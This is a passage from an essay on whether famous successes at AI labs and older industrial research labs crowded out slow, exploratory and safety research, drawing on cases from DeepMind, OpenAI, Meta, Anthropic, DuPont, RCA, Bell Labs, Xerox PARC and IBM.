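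Even then, the win might have caused part of the shared fall, because a showcase win at one lab can put competitive pressure on every other, as Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests. The comparison would therefore show how much a lab's own win affects its slow research, but it would understate the effect of wins on the whole industry.

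## What AI labs did after their biggest successes

No frontier lab has published how it divided its compute before and after a famous result. The nearest substitute is a record of which teams a lab started, enlarged or closed, and the reasons insiders have given. DeepMind's record goes back furthest because the lab had several famous successes before it faced competition from chatbots.

### DeepMind from Atari to Gemini

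In 2013 DeepMind showed that a program could learn to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, with the game's score as its reward. Google bought the company the following January. Researchers elsewhere took up deep reinforcement learning, which combines the method with large neural networks. Noam Brown was a doctoral student at the time and later helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he recalled that deep reinforcement learning "was the hot thing" from about 2015 to 2019.

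AlphaGo's victory in 2016 added to the enthusiasm for reinforcement learning. DeepMind pushed it harder than ever, according to AI Book Review, a newsletter that discussed Sebastian Mallaby's history of the lab. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Brown thinks this encouraged researchers to see human data as an impurity, so they overlooked how much a program could gain from training on vast amounts of human writing, as OpenAI did with its GPT models.

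DeepMind came closest to the success trap around 2019. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on Mallaby's history, states that the lab underestimated how much models improve with size and fell behind for a while. The best explanation other than AlphaGo's success is the taste of the lab's leaders. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, saw himself as a pure scientist, and he and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as engineering, which they might have done even if AlphaGo had lost.

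Even while neural networks were succeeding, some researchers worried about their popularity. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016) drew on anonymous interviews with 12 researchers in universities and companies, held a few months after the AlphaGo match. One compared the popularity of neural networks to finding a hammer and hitting everything with it, although "most things are not nails". Neural networks have turned out to be more useful than that researcher expected, since language models are neural networks too.

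AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is evidence against a complete success trap. It learned from large scientific datasets instead of playing games against itself, so AlphaGo had not tied the lab to one method. AlphaFold's success in 2020 also led Google's parent company to set up Isomorphic Labs, a separate company under Hassabis that develops drugs with AI and raised $2 billion in May 2026. Drugs take many years to test, so this success did bring money to slow research. Unlike most safety projects, however, Isomorphic could eventually give its investors a product to sell.

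ChatGPT changed DeepMind much more than any of DeepMind's own successes did. In April 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026) describes how he used "strike teams", a practice from his years in video games. At a chosen moment, managers suspend researchers' blue-sky projects and put everyone to work on one shared codebase with a defined goal. DeepMind had done this for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and did so again for Gemini, Google's language model. According to TBPN Digest, Google overtook OpenAI on benchmarks within two and a half years of the merger.

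Strike teams take people away from exploratory research before a win, because the lab needs them to produce it. After the match against Lee Sedol, the AlphaGo team could return to other projects. Gemini has no such endpoint, because Google has to follow each version with a better one, so a temporary suspension of exploratory work could easily become permanent. Hassabis told Mallaby that DeepMind had to move "from exploration to exploitation, from science to engineering, from research to products", and that this was difficult. The shift followed a rival's success. Hassabis later said in an interview published by CMSWire that Google had enough researchers to pursue both larger models and blue-sky ideas "with maximum force". Google has not released the compute figures needed to check this, so the size of the shift is unclear.

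### OpenAI before ChatGPT

OpenAI chose its first famous project, a program that played the video game Dota 2, partly for its visibility. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said in the podcast interview *What could make AI conscious?* (2021) that Elon Musk had suggested the game. They wanted one so complicated that progress would be "undeniable". In April 2019 OpenAI's program beat OG, the reigning world champions.

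Confidence in scale grew the most. Zaremba said that some people at OpenAI had thought reinforcement learning might be a dead end, and nobody knew at first how to approach Dota. To their surprise, existing methods worked extremely well with enough compute. This confidence formed well before the final victory. During the project, Szymon Sidor, a team member, said in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve. Zaremba conceded that the team had done more Dota-specific work than was ideal.

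The project also helped shape a future leader, Jakub Pachocki. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Farhi and colleagues (2019) credit him and Sidor with setting its research direction throughout. Pachocki now helps rank everyone else's projects, as we would expect from Levinthal and March's account of promotion. OpenAI retired the Dota program soon after the victory, so the win helped the team's ideas and careers more than it helped the project.

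A second public success did not save the team behind it. In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. The hand had the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice and succeeded in 20% to 60% of attempts, depending on the difficulty. A year later OpenAI decided to stop robotics research. Outsiders learned of this only in 2021, when Zaremba, who had led the work, mentioned on a podcast that he had disbanded the team.

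OpenAI had released GPT-3 about four months before the decision. Zaremba said that robotics lacked data, whereas language models could learn from huge amounts of existing text. He said that training on that text first gave a model "100X cheaper IQ points" than the robotics team's approach. He still believed in that approach and thought he would have continued it at a robotics company, but OpenAI's goal was general AI.

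Of these cases, OpenAI's robotics work comes closest to showing one project's success drawing effort from another in the same lab. Competition explains little, because no rival had yet released a comparable language model. But Zaremba's technical argument is a strong alternative explanation, and he could have made it even if GPT-3 had attracted no publicity. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* also suggests a commercial motive. Robotics is expensive, Microsoft had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and GPT-3 was becoming a product, with more than 300 apps using it by 2021.

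Safety research probably gained from the decision. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that other approaches, including learning from human feedback, had brought faster progress. Safety researchers had helped develop that method. Zaremba said that some aspects of safety had become commercially important with GPT-3, because customers needed a model that wouldn't insult people or leak secrets. These were problems with a current product, so the change is evidence of support only for safety work that produces results quickly.

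### OpenAI after ChatGPT

For a while after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, OpenAI took on more kinds of work. It backed reasoning models, showed its first version of Sora in early 2024, and later set up a group called OpenAI for Science. ChatGPT reached 800 million users, and the company's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion. The wider range of work suggests that ChatGPT's success did not by itself crowd out other research.

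In February 2026, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times described a later narrowing of research at OpenAI, citing ten current and former employees. Researchers were refused computing credits in the months before the article, and one person said OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. People working on Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but resources were so hard to get that "you always felt like a second-class citizen".

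In December 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks, and Anthropic's Claude was getting much better at writing code. Altman treated this as an emergency even though Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, was relaxed about Gemini 3. In an interview with Core Memory published on 1 December, Chen had said that OpenAI already had unreleased models as good as Gemini 3, and that the important thing was "to not get caught up in that competitive dynamic".

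Competition explains the timing better than crowding out does. OpenAI's code red came three years after ChatGPT's launch and within weeks of Gemini 3. Former employees also blamed competition, and one described a "crazy, cut-throat race" in which companies wanted the best model every quarter. But some of the narrowing began before Gemini 3, and Jan Leike complained about "shiny products" in May 2024. ChatGPT's success may have made OpenAI more sensitive to rivals, since it now had hundreds of millions of users to lose and a $500 billion valuation to justify.

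OpenAI may also have had more freedom than its leaders thought. Jenny Xiao, an investor who used to do research there, told the newspaper that the habits of ChatGPT's users were now a more durable advantage than having the best model. If so, the company could have let Google lead for a few months and kept more of its exploratory work.

The account says little about slow safety research. Its nearest example is Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy and left for Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with her departure said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. This was an urgent problem with a current product, and the difficulty seems to have been the task itself more than a shortage of chips. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left for a different reason. He suggested that the company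 was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted it, a change that can stop a team from publishing unwelcome results even if its budget is not cut.

### The dispute over continual learning

The best-documented case is that of Jerry Tworek, whose requests for compute and staff OpenAI refused. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he had spent nearly seven years at the company, helped build GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and run the team behind the reasoning models. By the end he wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew.

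The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* reports Tworek's argument that when a current model fails at a task, it has no good mechanism for updating its beliefs and internal knowledge. Tworek had once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning, the method behind one of OpenAI's biggest successes, which he helped create, would lead directly to AI with human-level general abilities. According to the article, he told Core Memory that the method had proved less powerful than he had believed, and he came to doubt that scaling it up would be enough.

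The argument over his requests ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, who preferred the existing design. Pachocki had learned from Dota that existing methods could go much further with more compute, which may have influenced his judgement. But he had also supported reasoning models when they were still largely unproven.

Ease of measurement may have mattered too. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki describes mathematics as a "North Star" for improving OpenAI's models, because progress in it is highly measurable. Reasoning models could show rising scores on mathematics and programming problems. Much slow safety research has no agreed score, which makes it harder to defend to a leader who thinks this way.

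Nobody can yet say who was right. OpenAI didn't run the experiments, so it has no results that could correct a mistaken refusal, an example of the hot stove effect. Chen denied that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research and said such research took most of the company's compute, but that doesn't settle whether this project deserved some. Tworek left to work on the problem elsewhere. If he succeeds, outsiders will get a rare chance to see what a lab gave up by turning down a project.

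### Sora's popularity did not protect it

OpenAI released Sora as an app in September 2025 and suggested that it might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video". The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for it and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The Disney deal collapsed before any money changed hands.

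Sora's popularity had faded by then, with downloads down 45% by January. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited in ARY News' *OpenAI Sora shutdown driven by massive costs and declining usage* (2026), Sora peaked at about a million users and then fell below 500,000, while it cost roughly $1 million a day to run. If the cost was still that high at the end, OpenAI was spending more than $2 a day on each user.

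OpenAI could still afford a million dollars a day, which comes to $365 million a year, less than 3% of its 2025 revenue. It was shorter of chips than of money. According to Tangermann's summary of the Journal's findings in *Slopped Out*, OpenAI wanted to free computing resources for coding and business products based on its next model, code-named Spud. In a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), the company also spoke of "disciplined focus" in its use of compute.

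The shortage of compute seems a better explanation for Sora's closure than the one Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* offers. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and closing Sora removed a source of copyright disputes and complaints about fake videos of real people, which may have made the decision easier. But the company kept image generation, which raises many of the same legal problems, and Brockman has also said that Sora needed a separate branch of technology.

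The pressure on OpenAI came largely from the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. By February 2026 it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. On 16 March Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic was a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users. OpenAI announced Sora's closure the following week.

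Some of the research continued. OpenAI moved Sora's researchers to simulating the physical world for robotics. Zaremba had suggested in 2021 that robotics might need very powerful video models, and had warned that they would use far more compute than text models. OpenAI was returning to a goal it had dropped more than five years earlier, with a technology that was by then too expensive to offer as an app. Closing a team can therefore delay its research rather than end it. But a five-year delay would be a serious problem for safety research that has to be ready before a particular kind of system exists.

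The Information, cited by Axios, reported that OpenAI also moved oversight of safety from Altman to Chen at the staff meeting where it announced the closure, so that Altman could concentrate on raising capital and securing data centres. Chen already decided much of the research budget, so safety teams may have gained a leader with direct control over compute. But they also lost some of the chief executive's attention, and Chen had to weigh their requests against the research roadmap he was also responsible for.

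### Projects that grew without a public win

According to Chen, OpenAI had bet on reasoning models by late 2023, before they had shown any success. Brown said much of the early research failed, but the leadership was "willing to keep investing in it despite the initial setbacks". OpenAI released its first public reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

Some of the people doing the work also had doubts. Hunter Lightman, who had been trying to teach language models mathematics, told Sequoia Capital that he changed his mind when a new model outscored all the specialised systems his team had built. He was also surprised that when the model got stuck, it identified its mistake, backtracked and tried another approach. The project therefore had strong internal evidence long before the public had seen anything.

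OpenAI's work on reasoning models counts strongly against the idea that labs fund only proven lines of research. OpenAI had a hugely popular product, yet it funded a method that many of its own staff thought unnecessary. But reasoning models were built on the company's language models, had powerful supporters and produced measurable progress within about a year. A safety project may have none of these advantages.

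In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Alex Wei said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he was one of only three people on the core team. Wei had been developing the technique for some time, and the team relied on work by OpenAI's training and infrastructure groups. He told Scientific American that they saw a chance to do really well and made "a mad dash" in the last few months. Small exploratory projects can evidently survive at OpenAI when they can build on its main models. A safety team that studies those models could do the same if its experiments don't need much compute of their own.

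OpenAI stopped running OpenAI for Science as a separate group, even though it fit with the company's other work and had an attractive public purpose. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former product chief, had founded the group to speed up scientific research with AI. Quartz reported that Weil left in April 2026 and that OpenAI divided the group's work among its model, product and infrastructure teams. The group's research tool, Prism, went to the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

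Later in the year, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow that OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes as unresolved for roughly 90 years. In October the company published hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results. Its organisation chart alone would have suggested to an outsider that it was losing interest in science, but either the work had continued inside other teams or the general models had improved so much that a special group was unnecessary.

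When a lab dissolves a named team, it may be ending the work, moving it, or giving it more compute under another manager, so the closure alone is weak evidence that the research has stopped. This is also true of safety teams, but their work is harder to track from outside. Anyone could see the mathematical proofs when they appeared, whereas a slow safety project could disappear inside a larger team without outsiders noticing.

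### Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude Code

In February 2023, Meta's long-established research lab, FAIR, released the language model Llama, which became very popular with researchers and developers. In the same month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a separate product group for generative AI, which took over most of the development of later Llama models. FAIR's success therefore helped to create a new competitor for Meta's chips and staff. The product group grew quickly, while FAIR continued with longer-term research.

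Meta made the heaviest cuts after Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. That summer it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and reorganised Meta's AI work under him. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs across FAIR and its AI product and infrastructure teams, but spared the new group building its most capable models. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, announced his departure the following month. The cuts came 32 months after Llama's first release, with a setback and a costly reorganisation in between, so competition explains them better than Llama's original success does. That success may still have weakened FAIR by moving its most commercially valuable work elsewhere.

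Anthropic's Claude Code began as an engineer's internal experiment. Within six months of its public launch in mid-2025, it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic then focused more on coding, but there is no public record of what lost resources as a result. The company had no video generator and had concentrated on language models from the start. In January 2026 it expanded Labs, the small group for experimental products where Claude Code had begun. This is some evidence that success can build support for exploratory work, although Labs develops products that it can quickly test with customers. The most visible loss Claude Code caused was at OpenAI, which closed Sora.

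### How far to trust these accounts

Much of the DeepMind history comes from people looking back after language models had succeeded. Mallaby (2026) had unusually close access to Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine*, but he arranged it only a week before ChatGPT's launch, so the people he interviewed about the years after AlphaGo already knew the outcome. In 2019 it was reasonable to doubt that a model trained on text would become so capable. If language models had stalled, DeepMind's decisions from those years might now look like a refusal to follow a fashion.

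With hindsight, Chen and Brown can also describe OpenAI's patience with reasoning models as wise, because the project worked. If the company backed ten unpopular ideas and nine failed, interviewers would still ask about the one that worked. Nobody has published a list of any other unpopular ideas OpenAI backed, so we know that it can fund unproven research, but not how often it does.

The Financial Times account has a different bias, because researchers whose requests succeeded had less reason to talk to a reporter, and some of the ten people had already left OpenAI. Even if all ten had been researchers, they would have been only about 2% of a research staff of 500. But later events supported at least one of their complaints. In February they said that OpenAI was neglecting Sora because it mattered less to ChatGPT, and in March the company shut Sora down.

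Tworek doesn't appear to have left with a grudge. *Jerry Tworek*, Stellar Moments' summary of his exit interview, describes the departure as a natural evolution. But he has an interest in the argument, because someone starting work on a neglected idea benefits when investors believe large labs can't pursue it. Chen has the opposite interest, since he needs to persuade ambitious researchers that they can do original work at OpenAI. Zaremba is probably the most reliable of these witnesses, because he spoke before ChatGPT existed, had decided to close his own team, and admitted he still believed in its approach.

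### Visibility, revenue and fit with the main line

Within those limits, the cases can be compared by how visible each project was, how much it earned, and whether it used the lab's main technology.

| Project | Public sensation | Revenue | Fit with the lab's main line | What the lab did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | None | Strong | Pushed the method further |
| OpenAI's robot hand | Yes | None | Weak after GPT-3 | Closed the team |
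| Reasoning models before o1 | No | None | Strong | Kept funding them |
| Tworek's continual learning | No | None | Disputed | Refused more resources |
| Sora | Yes, but fading | Small | Weak | Closed the app and kept some research |
| OpenAI for Science | Limited | Small | Strong | Divided the work among other teams |
| Claude Code | Mainly among programmers | Large | Strong | Expanded it |

Visibility alone is a poor predictor of whether a project survives. AlphaGo, the robot hand and Sora all amazed the public, but two of them lost their teams or their product within about a year. Revenue predicts survival somewhat better in recent cases, but AlphaGo and the early reasoning models continued without any. How well a project fit the lab's main line of work matches the outcomes best. Every project with a strong fit continued in some form, and the two with a weak fit closed.

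This is a small set of famous cases, and the judgements about fit are partly circular, because leaders often explain a closure by saying that the project didn't fit, and outsiders then classify it that way. Tworek's project is hard to classify. He saw continual learning as the next step for OpenAI's models, while Pachocki saw it as a less promising alternative to developing them further.

Successes also change which research a lab treats as central. Ilge Akkaya, who worked on o1, told Sequoia Capital that she first joined OpenAI's robotics team because robotics seemed to be the way towards general AI. GPT-3 changed that view of the company's future within months. Brown said that many researchers then lost faith in deep reinforcement learning, until o1 combined it with language models and brought it back. A visible success may therefore do little for the team that produced it but still affect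 every other project, because leaders start to judge projects by how well they fit the successful method.

Safety research on language models has benefited from this, since it studies the technology that labs now care about most. But OpenAI's main line of research changed around 2020, when language models displaced robotics and games, and again in 2024, when reasoning models succeeded. Researchers who start a five-year safety programme under one main line could easily have to justify it under another.

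## What industrial research labs did after their biggest successes

The oldest frontier lab, DeepMind, was founded in 2010, so nobody can yet say how a famous success affects an AI lab over 30 or 40 years. Older industrial labs have records that long. DuPont, RCA, AT&T, Xerox and IBM ran central research labs for decades, and each had at least one nationally known success. They also differed in how much competition they faced and who paid for their research, which helps separate the effects of success from those of competition and funding.

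### DuPont and the search for new nylons

DuPont's managers were arguing about slow research long before the company invented nylon. In 1902 the company opened the Eastern Laboratory to work on one product line, high explosives, and a year later it opened the Experimental Station for research that might help the whole company. According to *Measuring the Return on Investment in R&D* (Hounshell, 1998), executives asked both labs what they had added to profits over three years. Charles Reese, who ran the Eastern Laboratory, picked four successful projects and showed that the lab had returned about three dollars for every dollar it spent. The Experimental Station could not show any direct return.

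But a three-year review had left out most of the value of the Station's work, which had kept DuPont ahead of the government in smokeless powder, the propellant in military ammunition. When DuPont lost an antitrust case and had to give up much of its explosives business in 1913, the Army and Navy defended the company's research, and DuPont kept all its military propellant plants. The First World War began the next year, and DuPont made vast profits from those plants.

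Reese's case doesn't fit Levinthal and March's warning about promoting winners. In 1911 DuPont put him in charge of both labs so that the Station would concentrate on quick, practical results. Over the next eight years or so, he built a large central research organisation instead.

Nylon came from slow research. In 1927 DuPont gave the chemist Charles Stine $25,000 a month for fundamental research and told him to hire 25 of the best chemists he could find, according to Distillations, a magazine on the history of science. In March 1930 the programme produced the first wholly synthetic fibre and a synthetic rubber, later sold as neoprene. Nylon went into commercial production in 1940, 13 years after the programme began.

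In 1930 DuPont began to tie research spending to sales, but senior executives came to suspect that department heads were cutting research to make their profits look better. From 1934 the company funded any well-conceived project on its scientific, technical and commercial merits. It did not require research projects to show the 15% projected return normally needed for a new factory. The policy lasted until the mid-1960s. DuPont adopted it six years before nylon reached the market, so nylon's profits can't explain why the company was willing to fund research whose value it couldn't measure.

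Nylon's success made DuPont want more research. *Science and Corporate Strategy*, the standard history of the company's research by Hounshell and Smith, describes the post-war hope for "new nylons". Hounshell argues that managers misread the original success, giving fundamental research most of the credit and forgetting how much nylon had depended on engineering, manufacturing and marketing. The atomic bomb, which DuPont had helped to build, seemed to confirm the power of basic science. The company invested heavily in fundamental research for about 15 years, with diminishing returns.

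One disappointment was Corfam, a synthetic substitute for shoe leather. Kanigel's *All Shortcomings Have Been Eliminated* recounts that DuPont launched it in 1963 in the "reflected glow" of nylon, after research with roots in the 1930s, and stopped making it eight years later. In the 1960s the company also set up a New Venture Program to turn more of its research into businesses. Hounshell writes that its costs eventually forced DuPont to borrow money for the first time.

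Competition may also explain the falling returns. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* notes that DuPont had ample resources and few competitors when it developed nylon. In 1964 Time's *Corporations* reported that DuPont had nylon to itself for 14 years, the polyester fibre Dacron for ten and the acrylic fibre Orlon for four. Even if Orlon had earned as much per year as nylon, its four years without competitors would have brought in less than a third as much as nylon's 14. The post-war research may therefore have been nearly as good as the earlier work but less profitable.

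DuPont's research still produced returns. Ben du Pont, a former executive from the founding family, wrote in The Inquirer that for 40 years the company introduced a blockbuster every few years, including Teflon, Tyvek, Kevlar and Lycra. He could think of only a few failures.

Nylon's success led DuPont to do more slow research for well over a decade, which is strong evidence that a famous win need not crowd such research out. But a win can also leave research with expectations it can't meet. DuPont's managers wanted research that might produce another nylon, and when it didn't, they became less willing to trust researchers' judgement. Hounshell says that executives who could no longer assess the science turned to financial forecasts, and that people then distorted the numbers to get projects approved.

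### RCA after colour television

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) led the American radio and television industries under David Sarnoff, who ran it for nearly four decades. In *The Business of Research*, Graham (1986) calls black-and-white and colour television "pattern innovations" for RCA because people there judged later projects against them.

Colour television took a long time to succeed. RCA had put $65 million into it by December 1953, when regulators approved the technical standard, and eventually invested $132 million. Its first sets cost about $1,000. The industry sold so few that General Electric, CBS and Zenith withdrew their models, and RCA supported the technology almost alone until the early 1960s. The expense took capital from other new businesses, including computers. Colour television therefore displaced other work mainly before it succeeded, while it was still losing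 money.

RCA's central laboratory became more theoretical during the same years. Theoretical scientists made up 30% of its scientists and engineers in 1945 and almost half in 1955. Patent fees and government contracts gave the laboratory much of its freedom. Graham thinks RCA's product divisions would have funded little or none of the fundamental research.

An antitrust judgment in 1958 ended RCA's domestic licence fees from radio patents, which immediately put its laboratory under pressure. John Burns, the company's new president, had the product divisions help review every research project, and the laboratory dropped many small theoretical ones. After colour television became profitable and Burns left, Elmer Engstrom, a former head of the laboratory, became president and restored long-range work. Television profits probably helped, but so did licence fees from abroad and the government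 money that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957.

James Hillier, who ran the laboratory in the 1960s, worried that this protection wouldn't last. The rest of RCA was beginning to see the laboratory as dispensable, and he wanted it to develop a new product as big as television. In his words, the company had to see the laboratory as "a life raft not an albatross". The result was the VideoDisc, a player that used a fine stylus to read films from a grooved vinyl disc.

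RCA began work on the VideoDisc in the mid-1960s and launched the player in March 1981. The laboratory had learned from the high price and poor reliability of early colour sets to aim for something cheap and simple, so the player cost $499 and could not record. RCA launched it across the whole country at once, as it had done with black-and-white television. But customers preferred videocassette recorders, which could record programmes and play films that shops rented out for as little as $2. RCA sold about 550,000 players in three years and lost about $580 million after the launch.

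An earlier embarrassment may also have steered the laboratory away from tape. Its researchers had spent years on a videotape recorder, but Ampex, a small Californian company, brought out a usable professional machine first, in 1956. Graham writes that the embarrassment affected the laboratory's later judgements of magnetic tape, which looks like Denrell and March's hot stove effect. But RCA's consumer division kept developing tape players, and by 1981 it was selling recorders made by the Japanese company Matsushita.

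Sarnoff's record may have made him overconfident. In the 1950s he publicly asked the laboratory for three inventions as anniversary presents: a videotape recorder, an amplifier for light and an electronic air conditioner. None became a pioneering success for RCA. The air conditioner ended up as a small refrigerator, and laboratory staff joked that it made the world's most expensive ice cube. His son Robert, who succeeded him, kept the VideoDisc inside the research organisation. A manager on the project recalled in a memoir on CED Magic, a VideoDisc website, that as a result nobody criticised "the CEO's pet project".

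RCA's troubles had other causes too. Sobel (1986) argues in *RCA* that the company was already suffering from "dry rot" when David Sarnoff left, much of it due to his way of doing business. In 1971 RCA stopped making computers and wrote off $250 million. About 40% of the research centre's staff had been supporting that business, and its failure freed some of them to work on video players. The VideoDisc was also repeatedly delayed, and Roy Pollack, the executive in charge of electronics, thought it would have been a huge success five years earlier.

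Graham's account deserves more trust than most histories of failed products because the research for it began in 1976, five years before the launch, so participants had less chance to reshape their memories to explain the result. The account shows that a past success can influence the design of a new product, how the company sells it and the standards managers use to judge it. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 and soon gave up the laboratory.

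### Bell Labs under a telephone monopoly

When researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in December 1947, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and had no close rival. Telephone customers paid for much of the lab's research through their bills, at rates regulators approved, so the lab could continue its other research whether or not the transistor made money.

Some of Bell Labs' research after the transistor had little to do with selling telephones. In 1964, 17 years after the transistor was invented, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson used a Bell Labs antenna to discover radiation left over from the Big Bang. The lab also contributed to solar cells, lasers and the Unix operating system. The transistor led Bell Labs to do more research on semiconductors, but there is little sign that this work drove out everything else.

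Regulation also limited what AT&T could do with its success. The government had accused the company of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment, and the two sides settled in 1956. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, by Schnitzer, Watzinger and colleagues, explains that AT&T remained a telephone monopoly but had to license all its existing patents royalty-free. The settlement also kept it out of most businesses other than communications, so it could use transistors in its own network but couldn't move its researchers into developing computers for sale.

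Other companies benefited from the settlement. In the published version of their study, Watzinger and colleagues compared inventions that built on Bell's patents with inventions that built on similar patents from elsewhere, and found that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T was still dominant. An earlier version put the overall increase at 17%, mostly from young and small companies. Some of the transistor's pioneers had also left Bell. TUHS's *Background on Bell Labs and impact on patents produced after 1956 consent*, a mailing-list post about the study, mentions William Shockley, one of the inventors, and Gordon Teal, who joined Texas Instruments.

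In 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies under another antitrust settlement. The settlement left it free to sell computers, but without the local monopolies that had helped to pay for research. Some Bell Labs staff moved to a new organisation that served the local companies. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, an equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and two years later the combined company withdrew from most basic physics research.

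This decline was slow. In 1998 Hounshell said people at Lucent had told him that the owners of Bell Labs had never been more committed to long-term research. Those people had an interest in saying so, but this was 14 years after the break-up, so competition can't have ended long-term research at once. The collapse in demand for telecommunications equipment after 2000 probably did more immediate damage.

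Bell Labs is nearly a test case of a lab with a famous success and no rivals. Its slow research survived for decades after that success and shrank after AT&T's monopoly ended, as we would expect if competition affects slow research more than successes do. But AT&T lost its protection from competition and its regulated source of research money at the same time, so we can't tell from this case which loss mattered more. Even without rivals, a frontier lab would still need to find funding for its slow research.

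### Xerox PARC and the laser printer

Xerox grew rich from the office copier it introduced in 1959, and in June 1970 it founded the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. Scientific American's *Getting Personal* credits PARC's researchers with pioneering the personal computer, the graphical interface, the Ethernet network and laser printing. It adds that Xerox was much less successful at selling these technologies, and less interested in doing so.

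The laser printer was the exception. Gary Starkweather, a Xerox engineer, used a laser to write an image onto a light-sensitive drum like those in copiers. Xerox already knew how to make and sell copiers, and it brought out a large commercial laser printer in 1977. The writer Malcolm Gladwell, quoted on the engineering history website ETHW, claimed that the printer "paid for every other single project at Xerox PARC, many times over".

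The claim is plausible because PARC was small compared with the printer business, though Gladwell gives no financial accounts to support it. But the printer's profits came too late to pay for the early research on personal computers. PARC had its first personal computer, the Alto, running in 1973, four years before the large printer went on sale. Profits from copiers paid for that work and allowed slow research to grow, and the printer later helped to justify the expense.

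Gladwell also argues that Xerox developed the laser printer because its researchers were inventing the personal computer. People who could compose a page on a screen had an obvious use for a machine that could print it exactly. If he is right, a lab that had funded only the printer might never have seen its value, yet a manager looking at the accounts later would give the printer all the credit.

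Xerox entered personal computing in 1981 with the Star, an office workstation based on PARC's ideas, but at more than $16,000 it was far too expensive for most buyers. A family tree in IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* traces many of the root concepts of Apple's Lisa computer and Hewlett-Packard's LaserJet to PARC, so competitors also profited from laser printing, the idea that Xerox had exploited best.

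The laser printer doesn't seem to have taken money from PARC's other research. It was close to the copier, which helps explain why Xerox turned it into a business more readily than it did the computer. Safety researchers could have the same experience as PARC's computer scientists. A lab with a seemingly generous research budget might fund several years of work on scalable oversight and get a good method, but never use it because no product team needs it for the next release.

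### IBM's public challenges

IBM staged its two most famous AI successes as public contests. In May 1997 its chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM then retired the machine and later looked for another challenge that millions of people could follow. In February 2011 its question-answering system, Watson, beat two former *Jeopardy!* champions on the American quiz show.

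IBM tried much harder to build a business on the second win. It launched Watson Health in 2015 to personalise health care with Watson's technology, as AuntMinnie's *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* reports. IBM bought several companies for the unit, including Truven Health Analytics for $2.6 billion and Merge Healthcare for $1 billion (TechTarget). John Kelly, a senior IBM executive, called the effort a "bet the ranch" move, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ChannelE2E's *IBM Sells Portion of Watson Health Business to Francisco Partners* (2022).

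Dan Olds, an analyst interviewed by AIwire (2022), said that Watson Health was always IBM's example of how Watson would change the world. The unit passed $1 billion in revenue, but Olds attributed part of that to the companies IBM had bought. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of the business to the investment firm Francisco Partners for more than $1 billion, according to ITPro's *IBM to sell off Watson Health assets*. If the price wasn't much higher than that, IBM recovered less than a third of what it had paid for just two of its acquisitions, Truven and Merge.

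The quiz win gave IBM little evidence about whether Watson would succeed in medicine. Each quiz clue had an agreed answer, and the audience knew within seconds whether Watson was right. Doctors often disagree about the best treatment, and it can take years to find out whether a patient has benefited. A visible win is useful evidence about a lab's next investment only if the new task resembles the old one.

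The contests' effect on slow research at IBM is harder to determine. The company's scientists published far less in 2006 than in 1992, but IBM had begun to reward them for patents well before Deep Blue's victory. No public accounts show which research projects gained or lost staff after either contest. The clearest shift in spending was toward buying companies with medical data and software, but IBM might otherwise have spent that money on acquisitions in another field.

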